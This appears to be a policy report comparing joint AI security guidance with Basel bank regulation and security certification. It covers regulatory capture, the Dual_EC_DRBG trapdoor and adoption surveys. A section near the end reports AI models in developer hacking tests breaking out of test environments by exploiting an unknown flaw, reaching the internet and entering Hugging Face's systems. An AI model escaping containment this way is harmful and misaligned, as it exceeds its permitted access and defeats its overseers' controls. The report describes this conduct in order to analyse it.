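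One signatory's government had thus cut the others' citizens off from some of the most capable tools just as the agencies were recommending such tools. Foreign use of American AI did not end, and Anthropic has since released newer models, but the order showed that access can disappear within days. By the test applied to the other regimes, the guidance has not fragmented, because no joint text ever promised equal access, but the cutoff threatens it indirectly. Agencies agree on advice partly because they see the same evidence, and New Zealand's centre, for example, studies the risk by using frontier models. If only the American agencies can test the strongest models, the others must either take American findings on trust or write advice about systems they have not examined.

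### Texts and standards for different readers

Many differences that look like fragmentation come from agencies writing for different readers. France's ANSSI published recommendations on generative AI in April 2024, and in August 2025 it and Germany's BSI published design principles for systems built on language models. ENISA issued a framework for AI security in June 2023, five months before the first joint text, so the framework could not have departed from the joint guidance. These documents are for national administrations and for companies subject to EU law. They contain largely the same ideas as the joint texts, including least privilege, and the French and German agencies have also signed some of those texts.

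The Franco-German pairing has a precedent in certification. ANSSI and BSI both belong to the Common Criteria arrangement, and they also recognise each other's lighter, fixed-time product evaluations under their *BSZ CSPN mutual recognition agreement*. The two countries, which use similar methods, added the smaller agreement without leaving the larger one or disadvantaging anyone else.

Standards bodies pose a greater risk of fragmentation. ETSI has a European standard on AI security, CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards that will support the EU's AI Act, and NIST is working on overlays for American agencies. So far these bodies have different mandates. They will become rivals if a supplier has to meet two standards with conflicting tests, for example if one accepts an expiring credential where the other requires a person's approval.

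Evaluation could fragment in a similar way. The programme of the 2026 ICCC included a French proposal for evaluating products that contain AI, a Japanese approach to evaluating AI-based technology, an Italian one for certifying products in the age of AI, and a French laboratory's protection profile for AI. No shared method exists yet, so nothing has split. But the Common Criteria also grew out of separate criteria, and vendors paid for repeat evaluations until governments merged them. Unlike the criteria of the 1980s, the four proposals at least went before one audience.

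### When variety is useful

The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014) that some fragmentation in bank regulation would be beneficial. Regulators can't know in advance which rules will work, and if they all adopt the same flawed rule, banks everywhere make the same mistake. Basel's risk weights let banks hold highly rated mortgage securities with little capital, and banks in many countries held them when the market collapsed in 2007. Uniformity also makes such errors harder to detect, because no country is trying a different rule to compare against.

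Romano proposed letting members depart from the Basel standard only after a peer review. Other members would then monitor the departure's effect on the wider financial system, and could disallow it if it made a global crisis more likely. These safeguards address the objection that countries would use their freedom to attract banks with lax rules and leave others to share the damage.

Hardly any of the divergence in the Basel record meets those conditions. Britain postponed its rules to see how much capital American banks would have to hold, not to test an alternative. The dispute over cryptoassets comes closer, because members disagree about what the risk is and the Committee is reviewing the text. But nobody approved the departures in advance, and members probably won't compare the results in any organised way.

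In AI security, the argument for letting national rules differ is strong where agencies do not know the answer, as with prompt injection and the testing of agents. It would be useful if Germany required one kind of human approval and Canada another, provided that somebody then measured how many attacks each stopped. Nobody currently does this in either country, so agencies learn no more from two rules than from one, and companies still pay to comply with both.

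The argument for letting countries experiment with different rules is weak where the right answer is already known. Credentials should expire when a job ends, whatever the country, and agencies gain nothing by using different names for the same attack. The argument is also weak where a failure in one country harms others. Attackers can move between a company's offices, so lax rules in one country put offices in stricter countries at risk.

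Companies may also run similar systems even where national guidance differs. Most agents depend on a handful of models, largely American ones, and on the default settings of a few software suppliers. If one of those models has a weakness, companies in Berlin and Sydney share it, whatever their national advice. Romano feared a common mistake from the Basel Committee, but in AI it could come from the suppliers. National guidance would reduce that risk only if it led companies to use different models or to add safeguards that do not depend on the model.

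## How such regimes are captured

A shared regime can be captured even when every member adopts its guidance in full and on time. Capture happens when a rule-making body is steered towards the interests of those it oversees, one powerful member, or the participating agencies themselves. Critics of the Basel Committee usually accuse banks of capturing it. In AI security, the obvious candidates are the companies that sell AI, which know more about it than any regulator does, and the several agencies that write the guidance but also have the job of breaking into other people's systems.

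### Capture, consultation and lobbying

The economist George Stigler held that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry", a line that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes in warning about AI. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues that scholars since Stigler have been too quick to find capture. They often cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new railway commission because he expected it to come round to the railroads' view. Olney had an interest in the matter, and his prediction doesn't establish how the commission actually behaved.

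Carpenter and Moss define capture as a process in which a regulated industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. As proof, they require an account of the public interest that others could dispute, a shift in policy away from that interest, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused much of the shift. The industry's gain proves little by itself, because almost every rule benefits somebody.

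Much contact between regulators and companies falls short of capture. Rule-makers hold consultations to gather information from outsiders. Ordinary lobbyists ask for a particular rule, but their opponents can ask for a different one. Regulators and companies may also agree because they trained in the same field and read the same evidence. Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* describes a borderline case, in which regulators absorb an industry's outlook through contact with people they respect. This fits the definition badly because nobody has to intend it, and from outside it looks much like honest agreement.

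Four questions help to tell these cases apart.

1. Whom did the rule-makers consult, and at what stage?
2. What changed in the text as a result?
3. Who gained from the change, and who lost?
4. Could the change have come about without that influence, for instance because the advice was right?

Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, from strong capture, where the public would do better to abolish or replace it.

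### How large banks shaped Basel II

*From failure to failure* (Lall 2012) makes the best-known case that banks captured the Basel Committee, drawing on Committee documents, press releases and interviews. Lall argues that whoever reaches the negotiators first shapes the early drafts. The text then becomes harder to change at each stage, because regulators spend months of technical work on those drafts and banks start investing in systems to match. A legislature could still reject the result, but few legislators examine capital formulas.

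The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington lobby for the world's major banks, got involved early. Peter Cooke, the Basel Committee's longest-serving chairman, had helped to found it. In March 1995 its managing director, Charles Dallara, met a later chairman of the Committee, Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa, at a social occasion, and the two agreed to start confidential talks between banks and supervisors. The IIF set up a committee to advise on Basel II before the negotiations began. Lall then compares what the Basel Committee first proposed with what it finally adopted.

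| Subject | Committee's early position | What the lobbies wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses on trading | Standard formula (1993) | Banks' own models | Models accepted, then kept in Basel II |
| Loans | Weights based on outside credit ratings (1999) | Banks' own models | Models allowed for large banks |
| Credit derivatives | Extra capital charge | No charge | Charge dropped in 2001 |
| Securitised loans with the top rating | Risk weight of 20% | Lower weights | 7% for banks that used their own models |

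The last change cut the capital required for a top-rated holding of 100 million from 1.6 million to 0.56 million. Assets of this kind brought large losses in the financial crisis. In a 2006 Committee study, banks that used the most advanced models needed up to 26.7 per cent less capital than before, while banks on the standard method needed 1.7 per cent more. Small banks objected, but mostly after the second draft of 2001. "We didn't get involved until what turned out to be a late stage," an American community bankers' representative told Lall.

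Lall's evidence answers the questions about access, changes and winners well, but an innocent explanation is harder to rule out. After Basel I, supervisors had good reasons of their own to want weights that followed risk. But that does not explain why the Committee accepted such low weights, when economists at the Bank of England had warned in 1998 that banks' models faced "significant hurdles" and the Committee had promised to maintain the overall level of capital. A former member told Lall that the industry had persuaded the Committee that credit derivatives were safer than they turned out to be, and added that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks".

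### Access without control

*Transnational regulatory capture* (Young, 2012) examines the same negotiations through archives and interviews and reaches a different conclusion. Young agrees that lobbyists had unprecedented access, but finds that it did not always give them influence, and that the influence they did have sometimes made the rules stricter. His doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (Young, 2010), compares lobbying campaigns at the international level and in Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. It finds that no single condition was enough for success and that conflict within business strongly affected the outcome.

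The political scientist Roman Goldbach recorded what each of nine groups wanted from Basel II and whether the final text included it. International banks won on 17 proposals and lost on 26, a success rate of 40 per cent. The Basel Committee itself won on 28 and lost on 17, or 62 per cent. If banks had simply dictated the accord, they would have won more often. However, the count treats every proposal as equal, and permission to use their own models could easily have been worth more to the banks than all 26 proposals they lost.

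Young's findings and Goldbach's count therefore contradict the idea that arriving early guarantees victory, but not Lall's main examples. Pagliari and Young suggest in *Leveraged Interests* that the power of financial firms also depends partly on whether other businesses mobilise, because a bank lobby that can point to worried manufacturers or homebuyers has a better argument than one that speaks only for banks.

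Lall extended his argument to Basel III in 2011, when the text was new, but later events have supported it less well there. The IIF had warned that a rise of 2 percentage points in capital requirements would reduce output by 3.1 per cent by 2015, while the regulators' study put the loss at 0.38 per cent over five years. The Committee then set the minimum for the best-quality capital at 4.5 per cent, plus a buffer of 2.5 per cent, and gave banks until 2019. Lall expected the surcharge on the largest banks to be non-binding, but it became binding, as did the leverage ratio, which the banks had also fought. Commain (2022) notes that Basel III introduced demanding new tools despite strong industry opposition.

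Porter (2011), in *Third time lucky or out after three strikes*, proposed looking at whether a standard is hard on the industry and whether the industry manages to reverse it. By that measure he placed Basel III about midway between what banks wanted and what would prevent another crisis. Basel III would have required the 94 largest banks to raise €577 billion, and after its adoption the IIF mostly asked for clarifications and more time. But Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's financial regulator, thought core capital should have been 15 to 20 per cent. Porter also defended the Committee's contact with the IIF, arguing that regulators could not sensibly write such complex rules without consulting the banks and that the IIF was the most efficient way to do so.

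### Regulators who back their own banks

Neither Lall nor Young could see how individual regulators voted. Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues could in part, because the trade publication Risk.net had printed leaked accounts of the negotiations. In *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (2022), they combined these accounts with speeches, official minutes and newspaper reports to code where regulators from the UK, the US, Germany, France, Japan and the EU stood on 30 issues from Basel II and Basel III. They then compared these positions with the public comments of each country's largest banks, its "national champions". The counts below come from their 2023 slides, *Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, where each case is one jurisdiction's position on one issue.

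| Position of the national champions | Cases | Regulator opposed the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed, and the proposal affected them differently from foreign rivals | 36 | 28 (78%) |
| Opposed, with no such difference | 83 | 8 (10%) |
| Neutral or in favour | 53 | 0 |

Regulators never opposed a proposal that their largest banks accepted. Yet in 83 of the 119 cases (about 70 per cent) in which those banks objected, their regulators did not side with them. Regulators mostly fought for their banks when a rule threatened to disadvantage them against foreign competitors.

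One German official's remarks illustrate the pattern. In October 2015 Andreas Dombret of the Bundesbank called a floor under the results of banks' own models "a reasonable approach". In November 2016 he named "not introducing an output floor" as one of Germany's two essential aims in the negotiations. The Committee still adopted a floor the following year, but because it needs consensus, it weakened, delayed or dropped 11 other proposals out of 30. Those 11 appear to include all eight that affected countries' champions unequally, but only three of the remaining 22.

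The motive is less clear than the pattern. A regulator might defend its largest bank out of concern for the national economy, which is not capture by the bank. Haselmann and colleagues found that the views of small banks had no comparable effect, even where they together held a large share of the market. Officials who had once worked at a large bank also shifted the tone of their speeches further towards the champions' position, though chiefly on issues that affected countries unequally. Both findings point towards the banks' private influence, but the researchers concede that they cannot clearly separate the two explanations. Their data could also make regulators look better than they were, because an objection made in private and never leaked may count as support.

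Lall argued that Basel II served large banks whatever their nationality, but the voting data suggest that large banks also compete through their governments. What looks like one lobby may therefore be several national ones. In both accounts, small banks had little say.

### Capture by a powerful member

Some scholars blame the United States rather than the banks. Lall cites Duncan Wood, who argued in 2005 that the use of American power to promote American banks was the most important influence on the Committee. Lall replies that Congress was attacking its own regulators at the time for putting the country's regional banks at a disadvantage, which would be surprising if the United States controlled the outcome.

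In Goldbach's count, American regulators won 18 proposals and lost 18, a better record than the international banks had. He concludes that two kinds of alliance shaped the accord at the same time. Politicians and firms from the same country worked together for national advantage, while regulators and international banks worked together across borders for common rules. The voting data fit this account. Large members have more leverage than small ones, mainly because a standard is worth less to everyone else if the large members' banks do not follow it, but the record does not show that any one country controls the Committee.

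### Laboratories that vendors choose and pay

In Common Criteria certification, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory and decides which parts of the product the laboratory will examine. A laboratory known for finding problems may lose customers to a more lenient one. The computer scientist Ross Anderson warned in 2001 that vendors would shop around for the evaluator who would be easiest on their product.

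A 2008 case shows how security evaluation can fail. Anderson, Saar Drimer and Steven Murdoch, all at Cambridge, studied two card terminals widely used in British shops. They could tap one of them with little more than a bent paper clip and record customers' card details and PINs. The British payments association had described the terminals as "evaluated" under the Common Criteria. A commercial laboratory had examined them, but no government certification body had checked its work, and the reports were secret.

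An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers better evidence on what such a contract does. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues arranged for some factories to be assigned auditors at random, who were paid from a central pool and whose measurements were repeated to catch false reports. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report an excessive reading as acceptable, and the factories then cut their pollution. Pollution audits differ from software audits, and the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Still, it shows that the usual payment arrangement can corrupt results and that a regulator can fix it.

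The Common Criteria arrangement already provides some of these protections through government reviews, published reports and visits by foreign assessors. Shared protection profiles also limit vendors' freedom to choose easy requirements. But the vendor still pays the laboratory. Under the EU's newer scheme, a vendor may also choose and pay a private certifier, though national authorities must check a sample of certificates.

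There is no good evidence of widespread cheating by laboratories. They find flaws that vendors then fix, which suggests that most do real work. The more visible problem is that the rules let a vendor limit the evaluation to the part of the product that will pass. Developers would have the same incentive under a future scheme for AI agents. They could submit the service that issues permissions and leave out the model that decides how to use them.

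### The random number generator with a hidden key

Encryption depends on numbers that an attacker cannot predict. Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating them, is the clearest known case of an agency turning a security standard to its own purposes. ISO included it alongside other generators in a standard in 2005, and the American standards agency NIST did the same in 2006.

The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, which the standard supplied without a convincing explanation of where they came from.

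1. The generator holds a secret number, s.
2. It computes s × Q and releases most of the result as its random output.
3. It computes s × P to obtain its next secret number.
4. Suppose that whoever chose the points made sure that P = d × Q, and kept d. That person can recover the full value of s × Q from the output and multiply it by d. Since d × (s × Q) = s × P, the answer is the generator's next secret, and it reveals every later number.

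The generator leaves out 16 bits of each output, so the holder of d has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. Anyone else faces a problem that mathematicians consider infeasible, so only the person who prepared the weakness can exploit it.

In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG could have kept a secret number that would let them predict its output. They accused nobody, because outsiders could not tell whether anyone had kept such a number. The generator was also suspicious because it was about a thousand times slower than the alternatives. In September 2013 the New York Times reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had written the standard and pushed it through ISO. One memo described an understanding with the Canadian delegation and Canada's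 signals intelligence agency, after which the NSA "became the sole editor". Reuters reported that December that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened anything. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and removed it from its recommendations in 2014.

The NSA has not confirmed that it held d. In 2015, Michael Wertheimer, a former director of research at the agency, called its continued support for the generator after the 2007 warning "regrettable". Nobody has offered a good innocent reason to prefer a slow generator with unexplained constants over faster ones without them.

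Others can also exploit a design that could let one agency listen in. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper discovered that somebody had altered the software in its firewalls, which used the generator. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced Q with a value of their own, which the generator's design had made easy.

### Why allies refused Simon and Speck

Simon and Speck are ciphers for devices with little computing power. The NSA published them in 2013 and later proposed them to ISO. Delegates from allied countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, resisted. Reuters reported in 2017 that some of them, citing Dual_EC_DRBG, feared the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. Delegates also asked why the NSA had made particular design choices and found its answers inadequate. The NSA withdrew the weaker versions, but in 2018 the ISO committee abandoned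 the rest.

Nobody had publicly broken the full version of either cipher, so the delegates may have turned down two sound designs. A different ISO committee later approved both for radio tags. The delegates' caution was still reasonable, because they had alternatives and could not prove that the ciphers' author was unable to break them. An agency that has abused a standards committee once is trusted less afterwards, even when its next proposal is honest.

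The two cases also suggest that international membership offers only limited protection against capture. ISO accepted the generator in 2005, when an allied agency reportedly helped the NSA take charge of the text. It rejected the ciphers when delegates had independent expertise, a design they could study, and a vote.

### Intelligence agencies as authors of AI guidance

Most of the Five Eyes agencies that sign AI guidance belong to signals intelligence organisations, and two of these, the NSA and its Canadian counterpart, appear in the account of Dual_EC_DRBG. A trapdoor would be hard to hide in plain-language advice, however, because a security engineer can judge whether an agent's credentials should expire after each job without trusting the person who suggested it. Hidden weaknesses would be a greater danger in the technical material that may follow, such as a required test suite, a reference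 program or the cryptography behind agents' identities.

A deliberate omission from guidance would be harder to detect than bad advice. Agencies that find a flaw in widely used software must decide whether to tell its maker or keep the flaw for their own operations, and both the British and American governments have published procedures for that decision. An agency that knew a reliable way to hijack AI agents could sign excellent general guidance that leaves out the one defence against that attack. There is no public evidence that this has happened. But readers cannot find such an omission by checking the text, and other signatories can notice it only if they also know about the flaw.

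Some advice serves the agencies that issue it as well as its readers. Detailed logs of what AI agents do help a company investigate a breach, and they would also help an intelligence service that obtained them. This is weak evidence of capture, because security specialists with no interest in gathering intelligence also recommend logging.

### Industry's part in the AI texts

The 2023 guidelines credit nineteen organisations with contributing. About two-thirds are companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir. Most of the others are universities and research institutes. None represents the ordinary businesses that buy AI systems, or the people whose data those systems handle. The credits do not state when each organisation saw the text or what it asked for, and the agencies did not release a draft for public comment. The list is therefore good evidence that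 these organisations had access, but it does not show whether they influenced the guidelines.

Lall's theory does give a reason to watch closely for capture. *The Distributional Consequences of International Finance* (Lall 2014), which presents a later version of the theory, argues that small circles of regulators and industry insiders form wherever writing the rules takes great expertise that few people have. It names information technology as one such field. Frontier AI fits the description even better than banking does, because a bank supervisor has a legal right to see a bank's books, while a cyber agency that wants to study the strongest models generally needs the developer's cooperation. Agencies outside the United States may also need American permission, as the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed. An agency that might lose access has a reason to avoid offending those who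 control that access.

His explanation of why early influence lasts fits AI guidance less well. Basel II became hard to change because banks and regulators had invested years of work in it. The agencies can replace a joint AI text in a few months, and their May 2026 text went well beyond earlier ones on agents. Early wording matters more once a standards body has adopted it, as ETSI did with the British code's sentence on permissions.

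Published research on AI policy more often gives reasons to expect capture than evidence of it. *Law Proofing the Future* lists fast technical change, companies that know more than their regulators, and the concentration of most resources in a few firms. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points to the EU's AI Act, which relies heavily on technical standards and codes of practice and gives companies a substantial part in writing both. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), however, notes that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules that would keep competitors out. That is a fair objection to the theory that firms capture regulation to exclude competitors, but they can also capture it by weakening it for everybody, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. This seems the more likely danger when the rules are already voluntary.

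*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American government proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and more law. So companies were not overwhelming officials with technical material, at least not in public comments. The paper did not measure whether officials followed anyone's advice, and a company that can speak to an agency directly has little need to put its best evidence in a public comment.

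### What the guidance asks of industry

Some passages in the joint texts are hard to explain if companies wrote them for their own benefit. Under the 2023 guidelines, suppliers should provide secure default settings and free audit logs, and the May 2026 guidance would limit agents to low-risk tasks. Companies that sell agents want customers to trust them with contracts, payments and customer records, where the savings are largest, so they are unlikely to have suggested that limit.

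This counts against strong capture, but less than it would if the advice were binding. A company has little reason to fight voluntary advice, since it can sell the same agent the next day. Companies have more reason to lobby when a text is about to gain force, and the demands for secure defaults and free logs disappeared at that point, when the British government wrote its code. Industry pressure could explain their removal, but the government had left them out before the public consultation began, so the responses cannot have been the cause. Its separate code for software makers also explains part of the omission. Nobody has shown that a company asked for the change, so the available evidence justifies only suspicion.

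The June and August 2026 texts also encourage organisations to use AI tools for defence, which happens to create customers for AI companies. The advice may still be right, since attackers already use the same tools. The August paper's questions for vendors do not favour the sellers.

There is a good case for consulting companies on the guidance. Developers run the systems, see attacks on them early, and know which safeguards break the product. If agencies wrote about securing a model's training data without asking anyone who had trained a large model, engineers would probably ignore the advice. Companies also do not all want the same thing, and Young found that industry influence sometimes made the Basel rules stricter. A cloud provider with good access controls gains an advantage over careless rivals when the guidance recommends those controls.

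The banking record suggests that hearing from a few companies early and everyone else late is a greater danger than hearing from companies at all. For AI guidance, those heard late would be the hospitals, insurers and small firms that buy AI agents and bear the consequences. The agencies could publish drafts and note who asked for each change with little effort. Britain published both the draft and the final version of its AI code, so anyone can see which duties were loosened in between, but nobody outside the agencies can make that comparison for the joint texts.

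## Whether AI deployment practice has converged

Joint guidance improves security only if organisations run their AI systems differently because of it. The evidence on whether they do comes from official surveys, an audit of AI agents, internet scans and a few accidents. Nearly all of it dates from 2025 and 2026, and hardly any was collected with the same method in two countries.

Security vendors also publish polls, which are easier to find but weaker evidence. A company that sells protection for AI agents benefits from a finding that most organisations lack it, and outsiders usually cannot check how it chose its respondents. The choice of respondents can greatly affect the results, even in polls from outside the security industry. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from mid-2025, in which 62 per cent of respondents said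 their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. A few months later, the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an annual study by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found that only 21 per cent of businesses, and 45 per cent of large ones, had adopted any AI tool. The two surveys cover different kinds of company, but the British one drew its sample at random, so it describes ordinary businesses better.

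### What British businesses report

Ipsos ran the British survey for DSIT and the Home Office between August and December 2025. It surveyed 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities, mostly by telephone, and weighted the answers to represent all British businesses and charities. The survey left out sole traders and most public bodies. That year's questionnaire had a new section on AI.

| | Businesses | Charities |
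|---|---|---|
| Use AI, are adopting it or are actively considering it | 31% | 25% |
| Of these, have security practices for AI risks | 24% | 27% |
| Of these, plan such practices within 12 months | 38% | 37% |
| Of these, have no plans for them | 31% | 28% |

About 7 per cent of all British businesses therefore have an interest in AI and some security practice for it. The share with such a practice is probably higher among AI users than the table shows, because companies that are only considering AI have little to protect yet.

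"Security practices" could mean checking what an AI system is permitted to do or including one line in a staff handbook. DSIT's published results do not show whether organisations limit what their AI systems can reach, log what the systems do, test them, or require a person to approve risky actions. They also do not cover awareness of the joint AI texts or the British AI code, although interviewers asked about several other government initiatives by name.

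In the same survey, 73 per cent of businesses, and 96 per cent of large businesses, reported restricting administrator and access rights to specific users. Least privilege is thus a familiar idea for managing staff, but the survey does not show whether these businesses apply it to AI.

It is also hard to tell whether practice has improved since 2024, when Viscount Camrose put the share of AI users without such practices at 47 per cent. In the 2025 survey, 69 per cent of businesses with an interest in AI either had no plans for such practices or had only planned them. The higher figure does not show that practice has worsened, because the groups differ. The earlier figure probably comes from DSIT's *AI cyber security survey* (2024), which covered businesses in selected sectors that deployed AI, while the later one includes businesses that had not yet bought any.

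The survey has better evidence on how businesses respond to government security guidance in general. When interviewers read out a list, 58 per cent of businesses recognised at least one item. Of those, 46 per cent said they had done nothing and 38 per cent said they had changed something as a result, so about 22 per cent of all businesses reported acting on some official guidance.

Even that figure may be too high, because some respondents probably said they had heard of a scheme when its name only sounded plausible. The list included a code for software suppliers that the government had launched only in May 2025. Among businesses with fewer than ten employees, 21 per cent said they had heard of it, compared with 14 per cent for Cyber Essentials, a much older certificate for basic security controls. When interviewers asked without a list where businesses got their advice, 1 per cent named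 the National Cyber Security Centre.

### Security firms that know the code

Companies that sell AI security know the documents far better. For DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), the research firm Pye Tait surveyed 50 of the roughly 111 such companies in Britain between November 2025 and January 2026. Some 92 per cent knew the British AI code, and 86 per cent knew EN 304 223, the European standard that grew out of it. Without being prompted, about half named each document as something they consult when creating or selling services.

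This is the most direct sign that the documents derived from the 2023 guidelines have reached companies at all. But the sample is small, and firms that care about standards were probably more willing to take part. ETSI published the standard partway through the fieldwork, so some of the 86 per cent may have been thinking of its earlier specification. These firms also earn money by helping clients follow such documents, so they have a reason to know them that a hospital or an insurer does not.

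Providers who know the codes do not necessarily change their practice because of them. Those who knew the documents rated their expected influence at an average of 6.1 out of 10, with 5 the most common answer. Many who expected a strong influence said that the codes confirmed what they already did. DSIT describes the codes "less as a catalyst for change and more as a validation" of existing services, as Downs and colleagues' selection argument would predict.

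The firms could still pass the advice on to their clients, but few do so explicitly. Only 16 per cent said they referred to the British code when dealing with clients, and 14 per cent to the European standard. When asked what would help them expand, 70 per cent chose more client demand and 51 per cent chose legislation.

### What the makers of agents disclose

Staufer and colleagues examined the products themselves, screening 95 candidates and keeping 30 AI agents that can plan, use tools and change things with little supervision, and that have many users or an important developer. Twelve are chat applications with tools, five operate a web browser, and thirteen are platforms on which companies build agents for their own work. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, with a cut-off date of 31 December 2025. They asked the developers for corrections, but only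 four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

Some of those fields match practices that the agencies recommend.

| Recommended practice | What developers had documented by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Limited access | 8 of 30 limit what the agent's tools may do |
| Human approval | 3 command-line tools ask before sensitive operations such as editing files; 4 browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as payments |
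| Records of actions | 10 provide detailed traces; 12 offer no monitoring of usage, or only notices about usage limits |
| Isolation | 9 run the agent in a sandbox or virtual machine |
| A way to stop the agent | 20 have one; 4 that act autonomously have none on record |
| Cryptographic identity | 1, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests to websites |
| Outside testing | 3 report tests by third parties |

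The stop control is the only safeguard that appears in the documents of more than half the agents. The researchers did not test any agent, so a missing entry may mean that the agent lacks the safeguard or only that no web page describes it. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, so buyers often cannot compare two agents on these points.

The audit gives only a rough comparison between countries. Most of the developers are American, and five are Chinese. One of the Chinese developers had published a safety framework, while half of the 30 agents came from developers with such a framework. Staufer and colleagues warn that Chinese companies may comply with standards without saying so publicly.

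The business platforms matter most for an insurer with offices in several countries. Seven of the thirteen offer optional guardrails but document no sandbox, so the customer decides how safe the agent will be. HubSpot's platform, for instance, requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. The insurer's Sydney and London offices could buy the same product and end up with agents that have very different safeguards.

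The audit can serve as a baseline for the Five Eyes agencies' guidance on agents, because its cut-off date fell about four months before they published it. It cannot show what the earlier texts achieved. The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found little information about safety, but the researchers changed the inclusion criteria and the fields between editions, so the two are hard to compare.

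### Model servers open to the internet

Scans show what people have set up, whatever their policies are. Ollama is free software for running a language model on one's own computer. If the owner leaves it reachable from the internet without a login, strangers can use the model too. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, recorded 175,108 such hosts in 130 countries. According to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*, nearly a third were in China, and 48 per cent supported tool calling, which can let a model run code or fetch data from other systems. Strangers may be able to use those models to get into the owner's network.

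SentinelLABS belongs to a security vendor, but other researchers can repeat its scan, which is the main advantage of scans over polls. So far the repeats have not agreed. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, from insecurestack, reports about 25,000 servers, counted in April 2026 with the search engine Shodan. *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances*, a notice from Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT, gives a figure twelve times as high. The methods differ, since SentinelLABS counted every host that appeared in its 7.23 million observations, whereas a single search gives a snapshot.

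A repeated count with one method would be more informative. The insecurestack figure comes close, because it used the same Shodan search with which Cisco's researchers found 1,139 servers in September 2025. The count rose about twenty-two-fold in seven months. Some of the rise is probably real, since more people now run their own models, but the search engine may also have become better at recognising the software.

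These counts do not show whether organisations in signatory countries are more careful than others. Scanners detect only open servers, so nobody can work out what share of each country's servers is open. China's large share of open servers may mean only that many people there use Ollama. Many of the owners may also be hobbyists who do not know about cyber security agencies.

### Containment in developers' own tests

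In 2026, some AI developers failed to contain AI systems, though they ought to be the organisations best able to do so. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) described the best-known case in July. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability and had deliberately switched off the safeguards in customers' versions. The models were supposed to stay inside a test environment. To get the solution to the test, they found and exploited an unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted, reached the internet, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

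Between July and September, Anthropic, Google and Meta also acknowledged that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. All but Meta had contributed to the 2023 guidelines, so ignorance of the advice cannot explain their incidents.

These incidents are weak evidence about ordinary deployment because the tests asked models to attack things, which an insurer's claims agent does not do. Companies also have to notice and report an incident before anyone can count it, so a developer with good logs may look worse than a careless one. Nobody has published the number of tests that stayed contained. But the OpenAI case does show that even specialists can design a system to be isolated and fail to isolate it, and that only an attempt to break out reveals the failure.

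*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points in a similar direction. It scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that American AI developers began making in 2023, and the average company earned only about half the available points. On the commitment closest to the joint guidance, protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), the average score was 17 per cent, and 11 of the companies scored zero. Some of the zeros may reflect secrecy rather than neglect, because the researchers scored public disclosures and companies have good reasons not to publish how they guard their model weights.

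### Australia's compulsory controls

A useful benchmark for voluntary guidance is how well organisations follow mandatory security requirements. Australia's Essential Eight, a set of controls that includes patching, backups, multi-factor authentication and limits on administrator rights, provides such a benchmark. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) grades each body from Maturity Level 0 to 3, based on its weakest control. Since July 2022, Level 2 has been compulsory for non-corporate federal bodies, which are mostly departments and agencies.

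ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) covers 194 federal bodies, of which 94 per cent answered its survey. The table shows the share at Level 2 or higher in the year to June.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight controls | 25% | 15% | 22% |
| Limits on administrator rights | 40% | 31% | 46% |
| Multi-factor authentication | 54% | 23% | 34% |

The fall in 2024 happened mainly because ASD had made Level 2 harder in November 2023. Most of those bodies had probably not become less secure, but they had not yet caught up with newer attacks.

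The 22 per cent includes corporate bodies and government companies, for which the controls are only recommended, and ASD does not report the groups separately. Of the 180 bodies that answered, 101 were non-corporate. Even if every body at Level 2 was non-corporate, only about 40 of the 101 had met a requirement that was then three years old.

This suggests modest expectations for the joint AI texts. The comparison is a little unfair to voluntary guidance, however. A body fails overall if it misses a single control, but between 34 and 81 per cent of the bodies passed each individual control. Also, 59 per cent said that outdated technology had made the controls harder to apply. An organisation setting up its first AI agent has no old agents to work around, so it could get the permissions right from the start.

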